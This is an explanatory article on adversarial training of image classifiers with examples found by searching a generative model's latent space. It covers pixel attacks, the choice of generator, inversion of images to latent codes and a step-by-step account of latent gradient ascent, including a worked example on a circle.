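# Adversarial training with worst-case examples found in a generative model's latent space

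## Adversarial training and generative models

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Its best-known use is in image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph with high confidence. The usual method searches for such changes in the image's pixels. Latent-code adversarial training, which researchers developed from 2017 onwards, instead searches the inputs of a generative model, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. Every altered image is therefore one that the generative model can produce.

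### Classifiers, losses and norms

An image is an array of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each colour image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A neural network classifier $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes such an array $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible label. The loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how poorly these probabilities match the correct label $y$. Most work uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to $y$, which is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training images.

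An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, although it labels $x$ correctly and the change $\delta$ leaves the content of the picture as it was. Researchers usually secure that last condition by keeping $\delta$ small, and they measure its size with a norm. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|$$

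The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over the whole image. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a standard setting for CIFAR-10, every value can change by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. That $\ell_2$ budget also allows one value to change by half the brightness range if the others stay fixed, which is far more than the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows.

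### Training against pixel attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation in the formula searches for the permitted change to an image that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss on these altered images. If the whole expression came close to zero, hardly any image would have a permitted change that misled the classifier.

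For a deep network nobody can solve the inner part exactly, because the loss is not a concave function of $\delta$ and may have many separate peaks. A pixel attack approximates the solution. The cheapest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss for each pixel value. Projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls PGD, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

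$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ projects the image back into the permitted region. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it clips any pixel value that differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest allowed value. Training then proceeds as usual, with the altered image in place of the original.

To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points of higher loss could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks still correctly labelled 89% of MNIST's handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images.

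### Lower accuracy, narrow protection

Critics' first complaint about standard adversarial training is that it lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmark settings, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related architecture.

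Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial problem in which it is. One feature of the data agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many others are almost pure noise, but each leans slightly towards the correct label, and their average predicts it more than 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by twice that lean can reverse all the weak features, so their average predicts the wrong label. Any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem therefore has a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of at most 19%, however much data it trains on. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy.

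Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the adversary in this artificial problem changes the true label. Once all the weak features have reversed, the other label is more probable, so a classifier that switches its prediction makes no mistake. This is a good objection to the artificial problem, but it doesn't explain the loss of accuracy on real photographs. Stutz and colleagues attribute that loss to the noise patterns that pixel attacks produce, which occur in no natural image and which the network has to learn in addition to its actual task. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, instead point to training images that lie close to the boundary between two classes. When they weakened the attack on only those images, robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy rose.

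The other complaint is that the protection is narrow. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks typically weakens a network against $\ell_2$ attacks, as Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalist++*, and other kinds of change do more damage. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) attacked networks with six kinds of change absent from their training, including simulated fog, simulated snow and JPEG compression. A score of 100 means matching the best network trained against the attack being tested. Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 8 to 32 brightness levels lifted the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1, but lowered the average over the six unfamiliar attacks from 42.2 to 31.8. An ordinarily trained network scored 14.0 on those six, so pixel training still helped at the larger budget, though less than at the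 smaller one.

### Generators and the image manifold

Most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like static when displayed as images. Realistic images form a thin set within the space of all arrays, which researchers call the image manifold. In mathematics, a $k$-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat $k$-dimensional space around each of its points. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) caution in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* that work on generative models uses the word more loosely, to mean that natural images have descriptions much shorter than their pixel arrays.

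A generator $G$ supplies such descriptions. It takes a latent code $z$, a vector of $k$ numbers, and returns an image $G(z)$; the set of all its outputs approximates the image manifold. For a small change $\lambda$ to the code,

$$G(z+\lambda)\approx G(z)+J_G(z)\,\lambda,$$

where the Jacobian $J_G(z)$ is, as *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) sets out, the matrix that converts small movements of the code into movements of the image. With ten latent numbers and a 784-pixel image, the picture can move in at most ten independent directions at any point, where a pixel attack has 784.

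Several families of generator appear in this work.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks that train together. An encoder compresses an image into a distribution over latent codes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder then serves as the generator.
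- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these from real ones, and each improves against the other.
- StyleGAN is a GAN with a generator in two stages: a mapping network turns the random code $z$ into a "style" code $w$, and a synthesis network turns $w$ into the image. Lin and colleagues treat the synthesis network alone as the generator, because it is easier to run backwards from an image to a code.
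- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its training procedure has added to images. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network many times. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the image and can act as the latent code, though it is as large as the array that the model denoises.

A generator can be used to find where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues made a dataset of letters in 1,000 typefaces with a program that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so they knew the manifold exactly. They ran a pixel attack on a classifier of these letters and, for each adversarial example, searched for the nearest image the program could make. This was almost always the original test image, which means the adversarial examples were off-manifold and the attack had moved nearly at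 right angles to the manifold. They saw the same on real handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold.

On-manifold adversarial examples also exist, though Stutz and colleagues found them harder to obtain. They look like an 8 missing its tail or a pullover without its collar, and they often differ from the original in pixels more than off-manifold examples do. Since such images could occur in the data, Stutz and colleagues regard mistakes on them as ordinary failures to generalise. If that is right, training on them should raise clean accuracy. However, the argument depends on the generator producing realistic images, because mistakes on unrealistic ones need not resemble mistakes on real images.

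### The min-max problem over latent codes

Written for a set of training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the pixel problem and its latent counterpart are:

$$\text{Pixel:}\quad \min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

$$\text{Latent:}\quad \min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i+\lambda)),\,y_i\big)$$

In both methods, the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier's weights, and the generator's weights stay fixed. The inner maximisation now varies the latent code. The attack changes $z_i$ by $\lambda$, the generator turns the result into an image, and the attack uses the classifier's loss on that image to choose its next step. The search starts from the reconstruction $G(z_i)$ rather than from the photograph $x_i$. The code $z_i$ comes from an encoder or from inversion, which searches for the code whose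 image best matches $x_i$.

The budget also has a different meaning in latent space. Stutz and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ to 0.3. In pixels that is 30% of the brightness range. In their latent space it is about 0.3 standard deviations in each of ten numbers, which may thicken or bend a stroke and so change many pixels a great deal. A small pixel bound usually ensures that the picture keeps its label, but the latent bound alone does not guarantee this. The latent attack is also limited to images the generator can produce, which excludes the fine noise that pixel attacks depend on, so the latent problem gives no direct reason to expect robustness against pixel attacks. The generator is used only during training, and the classifier receives test images directly.

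### From 2017 to 2020

This form of adversarial training began with a failed defence. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (first posted in December 2017, revised 2019), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues considered replacing each incoming image with the nearest output of a generator before classifying it, to try to remove adversarial noise. They broke this defence by searching for two latent codes whose images look alike but receive different labels. An adapted version of the attack cut the accuracy of Defense-GAN, a published defence based on the same principle, to 3%, whereas earlier attacks had cut it to 55%. Jalal and colleagues then used the pairs of codes in training.

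In 2018, Stutz and colleagues returned to searching over one latent code per training image, which is the latent problem above. They used a separate VAE-GAN hybrid as the generator for each class, and their images were of letters, handwritten characters, clothing and, at small size, faces. Clean accuracy improved most where the generator was good, and the gain was smaller on clothing and faces.

In 2020 Lin and colleagues extended the approach to natural photographs. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 images from ten broad classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced every photograph with its reconstruction, so that all the data lay exactly on a known manifold. A classifier trained against only latent attacks or only pixel attacks remained vulnerable to the other kind, so they added the two inner maximisations in a single objective. Later work has applied the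 approach to other tasks. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) alters a generator's starting noise to train a detector of AI-generated pictures, and reports larger gains than from pixel attacks.

### Methods with similar names

"Latent space" can also mean the activations inside the classifier, and some methods that attack these activations have nearly the same name. In *Towards Speeding up Adversarial Training in Latent Spaces*, Qian, Shao and colleagues (2021) alter the logits, the raw scores that a classifier computes just before it turns them into probabilities. They lower the highest score and raise the second highest until the two are equal, then train on the result. This requires no generator and produces no image. The method is meant to speed up training, which took about a third as long as with a fast pixel-based method. Wang and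 colleagues, in *Robust Alignment*, also use "latent" for the classifier's internal representations, but their attacks alter pixels.

Some methods also use a generator but differ from latent-code adversarial training. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), small generators turn latent codes into classifier features rather than images. Other researchers use a GAN to produce a perturbation $\delta$ that is added to an existing image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes this approach from generating whole adversarial inputs. Zhou, Tsang and Yin (2019) come closest to latent-code adversarial training in *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation*. They push the classifier's hidden features towards the boundary between two classes, decode the altered features into an image with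 a generator trained for the purpose, and train the classifier on that image. The training examples are generated images, as in latent-code adversarial training, but the codes are the classifier's own hidden features, and the direction of each change comes from a separately fitted boundary instead of gradient ascent on the classifier's loss.

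## Choosing a generator and finding latent codes for the training images

Latent-code adversarial training needs a generator and a latent code for every training image before it can search for adversarial examples. Both limit which examples it can find.

### What the search needs from a generator

The search follows the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the latent code. By the chain rule, this gradient is $J_G(z)^\top\nabla_x L$, so each step backpropagates through both the classifier and the generator. Neural generators are differentiable and differ here mainly in how much computation this takes. A VAE decoder is one small network, whereas a diffusion sampler runs a large network many times for each image.

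A generator also needs coverage, meaning it can produce a close match for each training image and plausible variants of it. Finding the latent code for that match should be accurate and take little compute. Changing the code should not change the image's class, or the classifier will train on wrongly labelled images.

| Generator | Numbers in the code | Finding the code of an image | Control over the class | Main weakness |
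|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VAE-GAN per class | About ten | One pass through an encoder | Strong: each generator makes one class | Poor images on harder data |
| StyleGAN, space W | 512 | Optimisation or a trained encoder | None built in | Many photographs have no accurate code |
| StyleGAN, space W+ | 18 × 512 | As for W, but more accurate | Partial: the search can vary fine styles only | Less realistic images once the code changes |
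| Normalising flow | As many as in the image | One exact pass | Only if the label is a further input | Every pixel array has a code, even static |
| Diffusion sampler without added noise | As many as in the array it denoises | Running the sampler backwards | Only if the label or a text is a further input | Many network passes per image |

Generators that learn to perturb a given image avoid inversion altogether, since they take the image itself as an input.

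### One VAE-GAN per class

A plain VAE tends to blur, because an average of several plausible images gives a lower pixel error than a sharp guess that may be wrong. Stutz and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, as in a GAN. Write $q(z|x)$ for the encoder's distribution over codes, $p(z)$ for the standard normal distribution and $D$ for the discriminator's estimate that an image is real. The encoder and the generator then minimise

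$$\mathcal L_{\text{enc}}=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\lambda\|x-G(z)\|_1\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{G}=\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[\lambda\|x-G(z)\|_1-\log D(G(z))\big]$$

The $\ell_1$ term, the sum of absolute pixel differences, penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the encoder's codes differ from the normal distribution, and the last term penalises images that the discriminator classifies as generated. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance and had to be tuned. On handwritten characters, 2.5 worked for most classes, but the digit 1 needed 5.6.

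Inversion is then a single pass through the encoder. No later step corrects the code, so any error the encoder makes carries over to the reconstruction.

Using a separate generator for each class keeps the label fixed in principle, because the generator for the digit 5 is trained only on fives. Stutz and colleagues also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes. They cut the latent budget from 0.3 to 0.1 to compensate, but the search still crossed class boundaries too often, and clean accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training. The drawback of separate generators is that each class needs its own encoder, generator and discriminator, so the full ImageNet collection would need a thousand of each.

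### StyleGAN and its latent spaces

StyleGAN produces far better photographs but has no encoder, and there is more than one space in which to search for a code. The mapping network's input space, Z, and its output space, W, both have 512 dimensions. According to *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021), W reflects the distribution of the training data more faithfully than the Gaussian Z does.

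Neither Z nor W can represent most real photographs well. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) found that searching either space directly gave poor matches, and proposed W+ instead. The synthesis network normally receives the same style vector at each of its 18 layers. In W+, each layer gets its own vector, so the code grows from 512 numbers to 9,216 and can match an image much more closely.

People who edit photographs with StyleGAN were the first to notice a drawback of this extra freedom. *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) notes that W+ codes reproduce the original best, but that the same edit gives a worse picture from a W+ code than from a W code. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) attributes W's advantage in editing to the fact that StyleGAN was trained in that space. A W+ code with 18 different vectors may lie in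 a region that the training never covered.

A latent attack is also an edit, chosen to raise a classifier's loss. It therefore needs realistic images at nearby latent codes as well as an accurate reconstruction. There are two main ways to ease the conflict between these requirements. The encoder in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* keeps its W+ codes close to W and accepts a less exact match. *Pivotal Tuning* finds a code in W and then slightly alters the generator until the match is good. This suits editing a single portrait, but applying it separately to each training image would produce a slightly different generator for every example.

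StyleGAN also takes random noise maps as input, which add fine detail such as individual hairs. *Image2StyleGAN++* (2019) optimised these after the W+ code, because optimising both together was unstable. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions from about 20 dB to as much as 45 dB. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that ratio is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error, so the typical error per value fell from about 25 brightness levels out of 255 to between one and two at best. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, also describes using W+ for as much of the meaningful content as possible and the noise maps for high-frequency detail. For adversarial training, it seems sensible to hold the noise maps fixed during the attack, because changing them could bring back some of the fine noise that latent attacks are meant to exclude.

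### Normalising flows

A normalising flow removes the inversion problem by construction. It is a network $F$ that turns an image into a code and has an exact inverse, so $G=F^{-1}$. Flows owe this property to layers such as the affine coupling layer, which splits its input into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and computes

$$y_a=x_a,\qquad y_b=x_b\odot e^{s(x_a)}+t(x_a).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are ordinary networks. Since $x_a$ passes through unchanged, the inverse can recompute the outputs of $s$ and $t$ and recover $x_b=(y_b-t(y_a))\odot e^{-s(y_a)}$. The networks themselves need not be inverted, so they can be arbitrarily complicated. A flow stacks many such layers and shuffles the parts between layers.

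Training maximises the probability that the flow assigns to the training images, which follows from the change-of-variables rule:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(F(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

VAEs maximise only a lower bound on this quantity, and GANs give no value for it at all.

In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) used a flow called Glow for latent-code adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They argue that approximate inversion limited the earlier VAE-GAN method on such photographs. A VAE-GAN gives a somewhat different image even when the code is unchanged, whereas with a flow, a small enough change to the code always gives an image close to the original.

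*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) also compared a flow with a GAN on CIFAR-10. The flow's adversarial images kept the details of the photographs, unlike the GAN's. Neither comparison isolates the effect of exact inversion, because the generators differ in other ways. Yüksel and colleagues leave it to future work to separate this effect from the benefit of a better image model.

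Exact inversion also weakens the meaning of "on-manifold". A flow's code has as many numbers as the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and every pixel array has a code, including static and any example a pixel attack could produce, so restricting the search to the flow's outputs excludes no images. Any realism in the adversarial images must come from the small perturbation budget and the way the flow arranges its latent space.

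This seems to have been enough on CIFAR-10. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 in latent space, Yüksel and colleagues' attack moved images by an average of 4.61 in pixel $\ell_2$ norm, about four times as far as a standard $\ell_\infty$ pixel attack did. Even so, by a common measure of similarity to real images, its outputs were much closer to the training data than the pixel attack's were.

The flow and the classifier can be trained on different datasets. Yüksel and colleagues trained classifiers on 5% of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy was 81.2% with ordinary training, 86.9% when training used latent attacks through a flow trained on SVHN, and 90.5% when the flow was trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers suggest that exact inversion also holds for images unlike the flow's training data, which is not guaranteed for an encoder that has seen only one kind of image.

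A diffusion sampler that adds no randomness is nearly invertible. It can run in reverse, from an image to the noise that would have produced it, but each reverse step is an approximation. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more passes through the network. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed version of the image, and even an exact reversal can't recover detail lost in compression.

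### Inversion by optimisation

If a generator has no encoder and no exact inverse, inverting it means searching for the latent code whose image best matches the photograph. For the synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues, which have only a handful of latent numbers, a hundred gradient steps were enough and more made no difference. StyleGAN has 9,216 latent numbers, so the search takes more work and needs a better measure of how well two images match.

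Pixel distance alone is a poor guide. A slightly shifted patch of grass has a large pixel error although it looks the same, while a blurred patch may have a smaller one. To build OM-ImageNet, the dataset of reconstructed photographs described above, Lin and colleagues combined pixel distance with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and compares the activations inside it, which agrees better with people's judgements of similarity. For each photograph $x_i$ they solved

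$$w_i=\arg\min_w\;\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(g(w),x_i\big)+\|g(w)-x_i\|_1,$$

where $g$ is StyleGAN's synthesis network. The conference version of their paper places $w$ in W+, while the earlier preprint says W. The difference affects what "exactly on the manifold" means for this dataset. If the codes lie in W+, the manifold includes many images that StyleGAN would never generate from a random code.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, designed their inversion around the attack that would follow. Their method, AdvMix, leaves the coarse styles of an image alone and searches only over the fine ones, which in portraits mostly control colouring. They noticed that many different codes produce the same image, and that only some of these still give a sensible picture when the fine styles change. Their recipe looks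 for codes of that kind:

1. Draw many random codes, pass them through the mapping network and start from the average of the results.
2. Generate the current image $\hat x$ and compare it with the target $x$, both in pixels and in the activations $\phi_j$ of three layers of VGG-16, a pretrained classifier.
3. Keep the first 8 of the 18 style vectors, replace the other ten with those of a fresh random code, and generate a mixed image $\hat x_{\text{mix}}$. Compare its VGG activations with the target's too.
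4. Move the code down the gradient of the total loss, and repeat from step 2. The published code runs 2,000 steps, with a smaller step size for the last 500.

The total loss is

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2^2+\sum_j\|\phi_j(\hat x)-\phi_j(x)\|_2^2+\tfrac15\sum_j\|\phi_j(\hat x_{\text{mix}})-\phi_j(x)\|_2^2.$$

The last sum distinguishes this recipe from ordinary StyleGAN inversion. It tests the surroundings of a code, which a latent attack depends on, as well as the code itself. Gowal and colleagues do not compare the resulting codes with codes found without that sum, so how much it helps is unknown.

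Optimisation is slow. At 2,000 steps per image, the 69,480 training photographs of OM-ImageNet would take about 139 million steps, most of them through a large generator. But this only has to be done once per dataset, because the generator stays fixed while the classifier trains. An encoder is much faster but less accurate, and its output can be the starting point for a shorter optimisation.

### Measuring coverage on held-out images

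A generator may reproduce its training images well and still fail on new ones. The direct test is to set some images aside before training the generator, invert them, and compare their reconstruction errors with those of the training images. If the held-out errors are much larger, the generator has memorised its training set to some degree. Checking the errors for each class also helps, because a good average can hide a class that the generator hardly covers. A classifier trained on real photographs can also label the reconstructions. If the label changes, the reconstruction has lost information about the image's class, which matters more than lost sharpness.

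Stutz and colleagues used a test that requires no inversion. They fitted a flat surface through an image's 50 nearest neighbours in the dataset, treated it as a local piece of the manifold, and measured the image's distance from it. If generated images lie about as far from this surface as real test images do, the generator approximates the manifold well. On some of their datasets, the two sets of distances were hard to tell apart. Because the flat surface is a crude approximation, the test is more reliable for detecting a bad generator than for confirming a good one.

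Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole collections of images. It passes both through a pretrained network called Inception, records the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the resulting features, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_g-m_d\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_g+C_d-2(C_gC_d)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $g$ stands for the generated images and $d$ for the data. Lower is better. In the CIFAR-10 experiment above, the flow's adversarial images scored 3.65 and those from a pixel attack 23.61. StyleGAN's random samples scored 2.92, but that comparison favours the flow, whose images all start from real photographs. FID also reduces realism and variety to one number, so a poor score doesn't show which is missing.

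A flow reconstructs every image with zero error, so reconstruction error can't measure its coverage. The obvious substitute is the probability density that the flow assigns to held-out images, though high density doesn't guarantee that an image is typical. Gowal and colleagues point to the reason when they define the region from which AdvMix draws its codes. The density of a standard normal distribution is highest at zero, but a random vector of $d$ standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to $\sqrt d$, or about 22.6 for StyleGAN's 512 numbers.

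### Real images, reconstructions or both

Unless inversion is exact, every training image has two versions, the original $x_i$ and the reconstruction $G(z_i)$. Lin and colleagues trained only on reconstructions, which keeps the experiment clean but adds any flaws in the reconstructions to the training data.

They measured the consequences by testing on the original photographs. An ordinarily trained classifier labelled 74.7% of the reconstructed test images correctly but only 67.2% of the real ones. Accuracy fell less for the adversarially trained classifiers, by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. They report no results for a classifier trained on the real photographs, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost by training on reconstructions.

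Stutz and colleagues filled half of each training batch with real images and the other half with adversarial images from the generator. The classifier therefore still trains on the kind of images it will see in use, which is safer when the generator is imperfect. A possible side effect is that any blur or artefact left by the generator appears only in the adversarial half. A flow introduces no such reconstruction error, because $G(F(x_i))=x_i$.

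### How a poor generator shows itself

The most visible sign is poor images. Stutz and colleagues judged most of their on-manifold adversarial examples for CelebA, a dataset of faces, to be unrealistic. Even with the simple synthetic letters, the generator sometimes produced a malformed A.

Missing kinds of image are harder to notice, because everything the generator produces may look fine. Gowal and colleagues created this problem deliberately by colouring handwritten digits red, green or blue and training StyleGAN on sets in which red was increasingly dominant. They trained a simple linear classifier on the generator's variations and tested it on evenly coloured digits. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, the accuracy of a classifier trained on random variations fell from 88.6% to 53.6%, while one trained on variations found by gradient search stayed at 85%. So a kind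 of image can be rare in the generator's output without much harm, provided that the search can still reach it, but no search will find a kind that the generator cannot produce.

The most important sign is the effect on accuracy. The gains that Stutz and colleagues saw shrank on clothing and faces, and they disappeared when Yüksel and colleagues used the same VAE-GAN method on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy there was 94.2%, against 95.2% for ordinary training with the usual flips and rotations. Yüksel and colleagues used settings meant for faces, so better tuning might have closed the gap.

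On the clothing images, Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GAN with a search over shifts, shears, rotations and changes of scale applied directly to the real image. This restored the accuracy gain that was missing with the VAE-GAN, which suggests that the problem was the generator and not the general approach. Such transformations need no inversion and keep the image sharp, but they cover only the kinds of variation specified in advance.

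## Gradient ascent over latent codes, step by step

A latent attack on one image is projected gradient ascent with the generator placed in front of the classifier. The weights of both networks stay fixed during the attack.

```
Input:  image x, label y, classifier f, generator G,
        radius η, step size α, T steps, R restarts

z0   ← latent code of x                     (encoder or inversion)
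best ← z0
repeat R times:
    λ ← random offset within the radius η
    repeat T times:
        x' ← G(z0 + λ)                      decode
        p  ← gradient of L(f(x'), y) in x'  back through the classifier
        g  ← J_G(z0 + λ)ᵀ p                 back through the generator
        λ  ← λ + α · direction(g)           step uphill
        λ  ← project λ onto ‖λ‖ ≤ η         stay near the image's code
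        λ  ← clip(z0 + λ) − z0              stay in the trusted region
    if the loss at z0 + λ exceeds the loss at best:
        best ← z0 + λ
return G(best)
```

Each entry of the product $J_G^\top p$ adds up the effects on the loss of all the pixel changes caused by changing one latent number. The product discards any part of the pixel gradient $p$ that no small change to the latent code can produce. Backpropagation computes the product directly, without constructing the Jacobian $J_G$.

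For AdvMix, Gowal and colleagues use the same loop but start from random fine styles instead of the image's own, and search the whole set of plausible fine styles instead of a small ball around one code. Such large changes are acceptable only if the fine styles don't affect the label. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) estimates each class's manifold from the data without using an autoencoder's latent space. It does this with diffusion maps, a geometric technique distinct from diffusion models, and projects new points onto the estimated manifold.

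### A worked example on a circle

In a small example, the generator $G(z)=(\cos z,\sin z)$ maps one latent number to two pixels, so its images form a circle of radius 1. The classifier's score $s$ is the first pixel, the correct label is positive, and the loss is logistic, $L=\log(1+e^{-s})$. The search starts at $z_0=0.5$, here without a random offset. It takes steps of 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign and stays within 0.3 of $z_0$.

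At the start, the pixel gradient is $(-0.294,\,0)$, since only the first pixel affects the score. The Jacobian is the single column $(-\sin 0.5,\,\cos 0.5)=(-0.479,\,0.878)$. Their product is 0.141, which is positive, so $z$ increases.

| Steps taken | Code $z$ | Score | Loss | Latent gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.878 | 0.348 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.825 | 0.363 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.382 | 0.205 |
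| 3 | 0.8 | 0.697 | 0.404 | 0.239 |

A fourth step would reach 0.9, but the projection returns it to 0.8, so the search stops there.

The image has moved a straight-line distance of $2\sin 0.15=0.299$. A pixel attack with the same $\ell_2$ budget moves the image directly left, from $(0.878,\,0.479)$ to $(0.579,\,0.479)$. This lowers the score further, to 0.579, and raises the loss to 0.445. But the new point lies 0.75 from the origin, inside the circle, so no latent code produces it.

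The circle also shows why the search needs random starts. At $z=0$ the circle runs at right angles to the pixel gradient, so the latent gradient is exactly zero and the search never moves. A small offset in either direction lets it move, but one direction may lead to a higher loss. If the image's code is 0.1, the permitted codes run from −0.2 to 0.4. A start just below zero ends at −0.2 with a loss of 0.319, while a start above zero ends at 0.4 with a loss of 0.335. Several restarts make it more likely that at least one reaches the higher loss.

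### Norm, step size, steps and restarts

The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits each latent coordinate separately. This suits codes whose coordinates have individual meanings, such as the shift, shear, scale and rotation of the synthetic letters. The coordinates of a learned code often don't. A standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, but an $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the search move furthest along the diagonals. With a radius of 0.3, the corners of the permitted region are 0.95 from its centre in ten dimensions and 6.8 in 512.

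Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, derive an $\ell_2$ limit from probability. They start from random noise that leaves the distribution of codes unchanged:

$$z'=\frac{z+\epsilon n}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}},\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

If $z$ has a standard normal distribution, so does $z'$, because the denominator cancels the added variance. A change $\Delta$, measured from the shrunken code $z/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$, has log-probability density $c_1-c_2\|\Delta\|_2^2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $\Delta$. Limiting the $\ell_2$ length of $\Delta$ is therefore the same as ruling out improbable changes. Buzhinsky and colleagues also divide this length by $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of entries in the code. A typical random code then has a length of about 1, which makes radii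 easier to compare across generators.

The norm also determines the form of the step. Under $\ell_\infty$, the usual choice is the sign of each gradient entry, as in pixel PGD. Under $\ell_2$, the step divides the gradient by its length, and the projection is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\eta}{\|\lambda\|_2}\Big).$$

The supplement to Stutz and colleagues' paper prints "max" instead of "min" in this formula. Taken literally, that would leave overlong changes as they are and stretch short ones to the boundary.

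The step size and number of steps should be chosen together. Buzhinsky and colleagues choose the step size so that the search can reach the boundary from any point inside the region. The best-documented setting for latent-code adversarial training, from Stutz and colleagues, doesn't allow this. They use an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.005, and they keep codes within $[-2,2]$ in ten dimensions. Adam averages recent gradients and rescales each entry, so in practice each entry of the code moves by at most about the learning rate per step. Forty steps therefore cover at most about 0.2, which isn't enough to get from the original code to the edge of the region. Reaching the edge in 40 steps would take a learning rate of at least 0.0075.

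Random starts make up some of the difference. Stutz and colleagues draw a random direction and then a length uniformly between zero and the radius, which puts many starts close to the original code. Drawing points uniformly from a ten-dimensional $\ell_2$ ball would put half of them in the outermost 7% of the radius.

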